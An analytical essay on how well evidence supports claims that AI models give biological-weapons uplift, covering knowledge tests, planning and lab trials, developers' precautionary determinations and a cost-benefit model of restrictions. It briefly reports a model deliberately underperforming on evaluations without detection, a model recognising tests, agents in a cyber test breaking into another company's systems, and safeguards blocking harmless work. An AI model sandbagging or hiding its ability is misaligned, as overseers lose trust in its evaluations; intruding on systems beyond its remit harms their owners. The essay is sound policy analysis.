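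None of these documents defends a restriction on an adult's private choices by appealing to pandemics or cyberattacks. They share only the label "safety", so the third kind of drift is so far a matter of presentation. The label still makes a bad argument easier to miss. If an adult complains that a model won't discuss fasting and the company replies that it takes safety seriously, the reply sounds weightier than it is because "safety" also covers preventing mass murder. Few people want to argue against protections for suicidal teenagers, so a developer that defends "safety" as a whole may also gain some sympathy for a biology filter whose evidence nobody has examined.

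## How good is the evidence of biological uplift?

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success that comes from using a model. If p₀ is the chance without the model and p₁ is the chance with it, researchers can express uplift in two ways:

- as a difference, p₁ − p₀
- as a ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀

The ratio of two success rates and the difference between them can give very different impressions of the same change. Suppose someone with only the internet has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a dangerous project, and a model raises this to 5 in 10,000. The ratio is 5, which sounds alarming, but the difference is only 0.04 percentage points. If a model raises the chance of completing an easier task from 50% to 75%, the ratio is only 1.5, but the difference is 25 percentage points, more than 600 times as large.

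The extra harm a model causes depends on the difference between the chances of success with and without it. If that difference were 0.0004 and 200 people a year attempted the dangerous project, the model would add 200 × 0.0004 = 0.08 successes a year, or about one every twelve years. Even that small increase could be intolerable if each success killed a million people. But we can't convert a ratio of 5 into a number of victims without knowing the baseline chance of success and the number of people who would try, and for biological weapons both are guesses.

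Uplift also depends on what people have without the model. In most of the trials below, the comparison group had the internet but no AI. If that group had also had another company's model, the measured uplift would probably have been smaller.

### From exam questions to attacks

Researchers can't run an experiment on real attacks, so they study substitutes. The table lists the kinds of evidence, from least to most similar to a real attack.

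| Evidence | What researchers observe | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | Whether a model answers hard biology questions correctly | Whether anyone could use the answers |
| Comparisons with experts | Whether the model beats specialists on the same questions | Whether it could make an amateur as capable as a specialist |
| Written-plan trials | Whether people write better plans with a model | Whether they could carry out the plans |
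| Laboratory trials | Whether people complete harmless versions of the work | Whether they could get the materials, avoid detection and cause harm |
| Real incidents | What an attacker did with a model | What the attacker would have managed without it |

Only the trials measure uplift, because only they compare people who have a model with people who don't. Even after a real attack, the uplift would be uncertain, because investigators couldn't compare the attacker with an otherwise identical one who lacked the model. None of the studies discussed here involves a real attack, so the closest evidence they offer comes from laboratory trials.

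### What the models know

The best-known knowledge test in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks. The research group Epoch AI describes it in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The questions ask how to fix problems in complex virology experiments, often with an image to interpret, and the test's designers tried to write questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, even with internet access. This low score partly reflects strict marking. Questions usually list several statements, and a person gets the mark only by picking all the true ones and none of the false ones.

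Models overtook the experts quickly. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that Claude had gone from below the expert baseline on the VCT to "comfortably exceeding" it within a year. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded all the expert scores on its knowledge tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this later model did better than any previously tested model on three of four such tests.

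Comparisons with experts are less one-sided on other tests. The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and has also found models ahead of such experts at troubleshooting. But on ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to correct protocols, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% in early 2026, while experts scored 54%. Anyone who claims that a model is "better than experts" therefore needs to specify the test.

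Epoch AI considers public tests the only biological tests in current use with clearly interpretable results, because people can usually look at sample questions. Companies' reports often give readers much less information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares several of these reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another. For the best-described test in each report, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19 criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23.

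Even a well-documented test score isn't the chance of success in the laboratory. Suppose a project depends on five hard decisions, and an adviser gets each one right 61% of the time, about what the best models now score on the VCT. If a single mistake ruined the project and there were no second attempt, the chance of success would be 0.61⁵, or about 8%. If the person could see what had gone wrong and try again, the chance would be much higher.

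### Plans on paper

In written-plan trials, people have to use the model's knowledge themselves. One of the first was OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published in January 2024. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and some in each group could also use GPT-4. Participants answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers out of 10. With GPT-4, accuracy was 0.88 points higher for the experts and 0.25 higher for the students, and completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 higher. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they may have been due to chance.

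RAND published a similar study the same year, in which 36 people planned attacks in small teams. It found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI. One model slightly lowered the average score and another slightly raised it. RAND's teams used public models, which sometimes refused to help, while OpenAI provided a research version of GPT-4 with weaker guardrails. Both studies were small and tested models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence about current models. But in OpenAI's study the experts seemed to gain more than the students, a hint that later trials have made more interesting.

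Anthropic got a clearer result in 2025, when it was deciding how to release Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated in advance that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Although the result was within the acceptable range, the company tightened its protections.

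The ratio was much less precise than those figures. Anthropic reported a margin of about 13 points on each average. If the higher average were 13 points lower and the lower one 13 points higher, the ratio would be 50 ÷ 38, or 1.3. If the errors ran the other way, it would be 76 ÷ 12, or 6.3. Both extremes are unlikely, but they lie on opposite sides of the range from 2.8 to 5 that Anthropic used to separate an acceptable result from a worrying one. When the baseline is low, an error of a few points in it changes the ratio a lot.

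Anthropic has since repeated the exercise with newer models and more qualified people. Claude Opus 4.5 improved PhD-level experts' scores on a virology planning task 1.97-fold. In a 2026 trial with 33 PhD-level biologists, described in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, participants with models averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable. These trials are fairly strong evidence that current models help trained people write better plans, but a plan can score well and still contain one mistake that would stop it from working.

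A better plan also helps an attacker only if the later steps succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack needs a sound plan, successful laboratory work and successful use of the weapon, and that the chances of these without a model are 25%, 5% and 10%. The overall chance is 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.125%. If a model raises only the first figure, to 63%, the overall chance becomes 0.315%. Both the chance of a sound plan and the overall chance rise by a factor of about 2.5, but the first rises by 38 percentage points and the second by 0.19.

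That calculation assumes that the grade on a plan equals the chance that the plan is sound, which nobody has established, and that the three stages are independent. If the model mostly improved parts of the plan that a determined attacker would have worked out eventually, the overall ratio would be closer to 1. If it also helped in the laboratory, the ratio would be higher, but researchers can test that only by watching people do the work.

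### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 adults around Boston with at most two weeks' hands-on experience in the relevant kinds of laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

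The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved only a harmless virus. The researchers gave them goals and safety training, but no instructions for the experiments. Participants had to find out how to do each task, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

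The group with AI could use the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including GPT-5 after its release in August. These models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers registered in advance that their main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

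| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, participants with near-full attendance | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

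Each P value is the probability that chance alone would give the model group at least as large an advantage if the models made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05. On the main outcome, one fewer person succeeded in the group with models than in the group without them. The interval runs from about a quarter of the baseline success rate to more than two and a half times it, so the trial gives very little information about whether models help novices complete the whole sequence.

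The other results mostly favour the models. The model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

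These results deserve some weight because they point in the same direction and because partial progress matters if an attacker has longer than eight weeks. But the researchers looked at many outcomes, and a few will usually favour one group by chance. They also chose the combined estimate in the last row of the table only after seeing how few people had finished. That estimate gives an 85.5% probability that models help with a typical task of this sort, and the most likely benefit is modest.

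Hong and colleagues argue that their estimate probably rules out average help of more than about 2.6-fold. That limit applies to one typical task, and small advantages on successive tasks could multiply. Three independent tasks with a ratio of 1.42 each would give a combined ratio of 1.42³, or nearly 2.9. But the same analysis gives a ratio of only 1.32 for completing the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the trial shows no sign that the advantages multiplied.

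More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, although the researchers had expected this to be hard without someone to demonstrate it. This is worrying because it suggests that one barrier to amateurs is lower than experts thought. But it isn't evidence of uplift, since these people learned from videos and websites.

The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, which also had a representative on the advisory board. The developers' interest in the result is a reason for caution, but the trial was registered in advance and its outcomes were assessed blind, so it is hard to see how anyone could have tilted the main result. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design.

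### What the trial could have missed

Low success rates made the trial much less sensitive than its size suggests. Suppose that using a model doubles novices' chance of success from 5% to 10%. With 76 people in each group, we would expect about four successes without the model and about eight with it.

Chance alone often produces a gap that small. If four people succeeded without the model, 12 would have to succeed with it for the test that Hong and colleagues used to give a significant result. That is three times as many, when the true effect is only a doubling. Across all possible outcomes, a trial of this size has about a 22% chance of detecting the doubling, which is known as its statistical power. A trial would need about 380 people in each group to reach the conventional 80% power.

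Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which would have given a group of 75 about 90% power. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. Both groups did worse than those forecasts, and much worse than Hong and colleagues had assumed. At the success rate seen in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

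So the null result doesn't show that the models the participants used provide no uplift, and it is even weaker evidence about current models. The participants worked almost entirely with models from the first half of 2025, and today's models do much better on the relevant tests. The participants also had only a few hours' training in using AI, and some barely used it. Someone who has worked with such models every day for two years, or who has software that connects a model to specialised biological tools, might get considerably more help from them. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

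The trial's weakness isn't evidence for the threat either. A trial that could easily miss a doubling of success could just as easily fail to show that there was no uplift, if there was none. The main result leans slightly against uplift, whereas forecasters had expected success to more than double. Anyone who thought before the trial that models were turning novices into capable virologists should now think this less likely, at least for the models of mid-2025.

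The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, all the materials they needed and a simplified version of some tasks, and they didn't have to combine the steps into one project. A novice attacker would have to find a laboratory, get the materials and combine the steps without attracting attention. Models might help with that too, but the trial wasn't designed to measure it.

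### Why good answers did not make good experimenters

Test scores and laboratory results from the same period differ widely. Across eight sets of computer-based biology questions, novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Many of the models were also used in the laboratory trial. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The corresponding estimate for a typical laboratory task was 1.42, and the top of its interval was just below 2.63.

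Part of the explanation is that experts write the questions in tests like the VCT, using precise technical language and including the relevant details. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter and may describe the problem in a way that leads the model to a wrong answer. In the computer-based tests, novices using models did worse than the models alone, so a loss of this kind occurs even without laboratory work.

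Novices also find it hard to recognise a wrong answer. In the laboratory trial, the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences or materials for assembling DNA. People with models submitted their first orders sooner than the internet group, but got the materials right at about the same rate. More qualified people can make the same mistake outside their own field. In a 2025 experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, biologists with graduate training did slightly worse on an unfamiliar subject when they had a model's help, partly because its answers misled them.

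Some of the skill is also hard to put into words. Judging by eye whether cells are healthy, or keeping a sample free of contamination, is easier to learn from a demonstration. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without became more confident that models would have helped.

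Hong and colleagues found that novices who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. The number of photographs that people uploaded didn't predict success either. If novices had mainly lacked better answers, heavier users should have done better, so the result fits the idea that the novices' difficulties lay elsewhere. The evidence is weak, though, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

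All of this applies less strongly to people with training. They can already ask precise questions, notice errors and do the manual work, so a model's knowledge may help them more. The PhD-level biologists in Anthropic's planning trials gained substantially. But neither the trial by Hong and colleagues nor a much smaller 2025 trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues, with ten participants, tested how much a model helps trained people in the laboratory. This leaves a gap in the evidence for thresholds that concern experts and well-funded teams, such as OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

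### The newest models

The most recent evidence concerns GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61% on the VCT with OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off. That is about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's score, similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and nearly three times SecureBio's expert baseline of 21.6%. The model scored about the same on a new version of the test that is harder to beat with shortcuts, which suggests that shortcuts don't fully explain the result.

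The other results were mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than earlier models on a test about human pathogens and worse on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised knowledge. When asked to rebuild published biological AI tools from scientific papers, a version of the model without biological safeguards reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance. The same version scored 69.8% on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio concludes that biological ability showed no distinct step change.

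A model that can complete a long task at a computer removes some of the need for a capable user, so these results are closer to real harm than a quiz score is. But they still leave out the laboratory and the person, and the scores don't reflect many practical obstacles. For example, when GPT-5.6 Sol found a way around certain DNA checks in an earlier assessment, SecureBio noted that the method would be inconvenient for a malicious person to carry out.

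The scores also overstate the help that the public can get, because SecureBio counts only the questions that the model answered. Every version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused all the requests in the test on DNA checks when it had the safeguards that ordinary users have. With the classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a revised version that refused them all. The outside testing had this effect even though it was quick, with SecureBio getting access on October 26 and giving its first findings four days later.

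OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biological tests that inform the High threshold from those for Critical, and adds a third group for information only. OpenAI rates the model High in biology and chemistry. This rating isn't independent evidence of uplift, because OpenAI sometimes gives it as a precaution. It did so for ChatGPT agent in 2025, when, according to that product's system card, it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could help a novice enough to meet the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, finds that GPT-6.2's results fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly on those for Critical. He doubts that the model has reached Critical but isn't confident.

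The card also describes several new tests, which Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes at length. In one, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, and its predictions are checked against 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model couldn't have memorised unpublished results, but with only 21 of them, a single wrong prediction lowers its accuracy by almost 5 percentage points. In another test, the model invents new methods for making predictions in biology, which are graded on accuracy and novelty.

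OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw dangerous ideas out of a version without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might at an early stage. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into novel threats. This is useful evidence against one route to the Critical level, but it is the judgement of two people, from an exercise whose details OpenAI has good reason to keep secret. Because the prompts were undemanding, it also doesn't show what an expert could get by pressing the model hard.

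Weak results are reassuring only if they reflect the model's full ability. A low score used to mean mainly that a model couldn't do something, but testers now also have to consider whether it did badly on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, and Mowshowitz worries that its biology scores might therefore understate its ability. There is no direct evidence that either model held back on biology.

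A simulation by Sequitur Research differs most from the older tests. It measures how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra can do without guidance once it starts. The model has to plan several weeks of experiments on harmless organisms, run the instruments, recover from its own mistakes and interpret the data. OpenAI doesn't yet have a score for this test that would indicate worrying uplift, so a high result would be hard to interpret. If models become able to run real laboratories, the poor manual skills and bad questions that held back the novices of 2025 will matter much less. However, the simulation assumes an advanced and well-resourced facility, and someone who can use one unsupervised is probably closer to Anthropic's well-funded team than to an amateur with a science degree.

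## Is "we cannot rule it out" enough to restrict access?

Developers have to decide about each model before the evidence on biology is settled. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 about ten weeks apart in autumn 2026, while the laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks before analysis could begin. Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded with precautionary determinations, in which they treat a threshold as crossed because they can't show that it hasn't been.

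### Two decisions in 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that a model needed the stronger ASL-3 protections if it reached a capability threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below one. Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below. But the model had improved at some tasks related to biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to have the protections ready for its next most advanced model, whether or not that model needed them.

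That model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 at some of the substitute tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. The trial of written plans was more reassuring. Anthropic switched on the stronger protections because it "could not rule out the need" for them, though it had not determined that Opus 4 needed them. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved less, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold.

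By Anthropic's own description of its policy, uncertainty about whether a model had crossed the threshold was enough to require the protections, although the company presented its decision as a voluntary early step. It did limit the burden on users. Its classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, and they were meant to stop long sequences of help rather than single facts that anyone could look up. Anthropic also said it might remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

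OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web, run code and use a person's connected files. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI rated it High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without firm evidence of uplift. OpenAI has since described this as a general practice in its Frontier Governance Framework, writing that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence that it has occurred".

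Direct evidence in biology would be something like a novice making a weapon with the model's help, which nobody will arrange as a test. But if the lack of direct evidence never counted against restricting access, a company could restrict every model it makes. In practice both companies had indirect evidence. Anthropic had Opus 4's better results, and OpenAI had found a month before the launch that its models were approaching the High threshold. Neither company has said how much indirect evidence is enough.

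OpenAI explains that some of the tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has. Now that new models beat experts on tests such as the VCT, nearly all of them pass, so these tests no longer help much in picking out the dangerous ones.

### Astra and the evidence on cyberattacks

OpenAI's decision about Astra in August 2026 also began as a precaution, but 25 days later the company concluded that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

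OpenAI first tested Astra on a public benchmark that requires a model to write working attacks on known software flaws, and Astra scored 100%. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks.

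This evidence has some gaps, but they are small compared with those in biology. OpenAI extrapolated to "many" systems from one browser and one operating system, and outsiders can't easily judge how much the experts contributed. The benchmark scores also came from a version with access that OpenAI gives approved defenders but not ordinary users. But testers can attack a copy of real software without hurting anyone and see whether the attack works, whereas a biology test has to stop at a written plan or a harmless virus.

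There have also been real attacks. In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents running one of OpenAI's cyber tests broke into another company's systems, though Astra was not involved. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cyber operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise since September in attacks using AI. The centre considered these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. Such attacks are the sort of harm OpenAI's High threshold describes. The evidence for the new kinds of attack in the Critical threshold still comes mainly from tests.

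Biology has a record of misuse too. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company stopped research that could have led to biological weapons. Such cases are good evidence that some people attempt this research, but they don't show how much the model would have helped them. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's report, which involved illicit copying, concerned its most capable models. That may mean that the safeguards work, that attackers find cheaper models good enough, or that Anthropic missed something.

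Even when developers have firm evidence of what a model can do, they still have to decide how much to block. OpenAI released Astra to the public on September 3 but reserved its most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. The company expected its safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they may block work unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff when it strengthened the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5. It acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Both developers know their models are capable, and are being cautious because they can't tell which users are attackers.

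### Anthropic's biology findings in 2026

Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is the public form, with strong biology and cyber safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. The company assesses the model against its two biology thresholds at each release.

| Model | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
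|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Not ruled out, so stronger protections applied | No need for the next level of protections |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | "Conservatively" treated as crossed | Not crossed, with some uncertainty |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Biology safeguards kept on the public form | Not crossed |

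Anthropic is less certain about known weapons than its summaries suggest. The opening pages of its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 state that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", referring to the company's known-weapons threshold, but the detailed section says only that the model "may cross" it. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, on which Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable, and it beat the expert average on the VCT by a wide margin. But on a test of evading DNA suppliers' checks, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, well below even the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern.

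The finding on novel weapons depends more on expert opinion. Specialists tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model and rated its help on a scale of 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Of three chemistry experts, two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for help at the level of a world-leading expert. Reviewers also found that the model presented guesses as real figures. People who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch these.

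In another exercise, Anthropic had five teams spend 16 hours designing a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had microbiologists without that training. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the model largely made up for the missing expertise. Since the novel-weapons threshold is about whether a model can replace scarce experts, this result counts against a verdict of "not crossed". It is weak evidence, because there were only five teams and the specialists were not among the few people in the world whom the threshold concerns.

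Outsiders have mostly agreed with Anthropic. *Review of the CB risk determination* accepts that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the threshold, but objects that the finding may depend on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) also agrees about the next model, Mythos 5.2, but asks what higher number would have changed the verdict. In the exercise for that model, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without it, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a stated cutoff, it is hard to know whether 20 days or a score of 5 would have changed the verdict.

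When Anthropic is unsure whether a model has crossed its threshold for known weapons, it treats the threshold as crossed. If the doubt is about novel weapons, it finds that the model has not crossed the threshold but applies wider biology safeguards anyway. A scientist using the public model would hardly notice which approach Anthropic had taken. Anthropic has handled automated research similarly. In February 2026, it wrote that confidently ruling out that threshold was getting harder, and it chose to publish reports on the risk of sabotage without declaring the threshold crossed.

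### The precautionary argument

The case for restricting a model under this kind of uncertainty has five premises:

1. A model with the ability in question could contribute to a catastrophe that nobody could undo.
2. There is a realistic chance that this model has the ability.
3. Better evidence won't arrive before the harm could.
4. The restriction would make the catastrophe less likely.
5. The costs of the restriction, including any harm it causes, are acceptable given the risk it removes.

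"We cannot rule it out" supports at most the second premise. A developer may be unable to rule something out because the results are worrying or because it has hardly looked. Opus 4's results were somewhat worrying, so that decision is easier to defend than the phrase alone suggests.

The third premise is partly under the developer's control, because the developer chooses the release date. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it tested the model and its safeguards. In biology, a few weeks would not be enough to determine a model's status, and Anthropic notes that this takes longer the closer the model gets to a threshold. The fourth premise depends partly on what attackers could get elsewhere. Philosophers have argued mostly about the fifth premise.

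Stephen Gardiner defended a limited form of precaution in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would apply maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and can't accept some of the possible outcomes of the other options. The outcomes considered must also be realistic, which excludes disasters that are merely imaginable.

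Biological weapons arguably satisfy most of these conditions. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because a vaccine designer will mind losing a paragraph on how viruses escape immunity, even if a schoolteacher may not mind much. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a filter on a narrow set of dangerous tasks better than it supports a block on all of biology.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that stronger versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance. He points out that regulation carries risks too, so a rule against taking any serious risk would forbid both the regulation and the thing regulated. He thinks people don't notice this because they concentrate on some dangers and overlook others. Sunstein does allow special caution about catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as the costs of the caution are also considered.

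AI safeguards might harm some people. OpenAI concedes that its safety checks can stop defensive security work, and patients may suffer if a hospital's staff find a security flaw a week late as a result. In biology, Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. Patients who miss out on a treatment are third parties who have not consented to the loss, just like the victims of an attack, so the harm principle can't decide between them.

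Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) offers a way to answer Sunstein. Steel holds that uncertainty alone doesn't justify inaction against a serious threat, but that precautions must be proportionate. Proportionality includes consistency, which means that the standard of evidence that justifies a precaution must not also justify rejecting it. Suppose a developer blocks a subject because it can't rule out that the model would help someone build a weapon. A critic can reply that nobody can rule out that the block will delay a vaccine in the next pandemic. The developer needs a stricter standard that the danger meets and the objection doesn't, such as a known route to mass harm together with measured help from the model. Both sides then have to produce evidence, and the developer's may not be enough to justify the block.

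The other part of proportionality is efficiency. Steel would choose the least costly of the precautions that would deal with the threat and pass the test of consistency.

### An example with invented numbers

A rough calculation can indicate which of these uncertainties matter most. The average number of deaths that a restriction prevents in a year is

attempts a year × added chance of success × deaths per success × share of the added risk prevented.

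Suppose 20 people or groups attempt a biological attack each year, and unrestricted access to the model would raise each one's chance of success by 5 in 10,000. If a successful attack would kill 10,000 people and restricting access would remove half of the added risk, the restriction would prevent 20 × 0.0005 × 10,000 × 0.5 = 50 deaths a year.

To estimate the cost, suppose that five million users each lose $20 worth of time and useful answers a year, or $100 million in total. If society would pay up to $10 million to prevent one death, preventing the 50 deaths is worth $500 million, five times the cost. The benefit equals the cost when the added chance of success is 1 in 10,000. The table varies that chance and keeps the other inputs fixed.

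| Added chance of success per attempt | Deaths prevented a year | Value | Compared with the $100 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | $10 million | One tenth |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $100 million | Equal |
| 5 in 10,000 | 50 | $500 million | 5 times |
| 5 in 1,000 | 500 | $5 billion | 50 times |

An informed person could believe any of these rows. A trial like the one with 153 novices could easily miss a rise of five percentage points in success at laboratory tasks, which is 500 times the break-even figure of 1 in 10,000. No affordable trial could directly measure a difference as small as the break-even figure.

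The number of attempts is nearly as uncertain, and the break-even point is inversely proportional to it. With two attempts a year, the model would have to add 1 in 1,000 to the chance of success for the restriction to break even, compared with 1 in 100,000 for 200 attempts. The share of risk prevented matters in the same way. If restrictions removed only 5% of the added risk, the break-even point would rise to 1 in 1,000. That share depends on the safeguards being switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later had to correct a safety report.

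The calculation can also include Sunstein's objection. The restriction in the example has a net benefit of $400 million a year, equivalent to preventing 40 deaths. If it also delayed medical research or security work enough to cause 40 deaths a year, those deaths would cancel out the benefit. Nobody has measured how many deaths such delays would cause, either.

Experience wouldn't resolve the matter quickly. In the original example, the restriction prevents 0.005 attacks a year, or one every 200 years. A decade without an attack would be almost equally likely whether the safeguards worked perfectly or not at all.

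Gardiner might say that in this situation we should stop calculating and avoid the worst outcome. That is reasonable if the restriction costs little. But when the result can range from a tenth of the cost to fifty times the cost, a developer can get almost any answer it wants by choosing the inputs, so it should at least publish them. Cyber risk is easier to estimate because investigators can count many of the attempts and testers can watch a model succeed or fail. This leaves a developer less room to guess in its own favor.

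### Breadth, duration and an end

A broader restriction should require stronger evidence, because the break-even chance rises in proportion to the restriction's cost. If the restriction in the example cost users $1 billion a year instead of $100 million, the model would have to add at least 1 in 1,000 to an attacker's chance of success to justify it, ten times as much as before.

A restriction can be narrowed without changing the model, as happened with Claude Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to Claude Opus 5, an older and less capable model. In August 2026, it rewrote the classifier's rules to allow harmless uses such as interpreting lab results, and Constantin reports that this cut diverted questions by about 85%. If the costs in the example fell by the same proportion, from $100 million to $15 million, and the filter still stopped as many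 attackers, the break-even point would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 100,000. With a better filter, weaker evidence can therefore be enough to justify a restriction.

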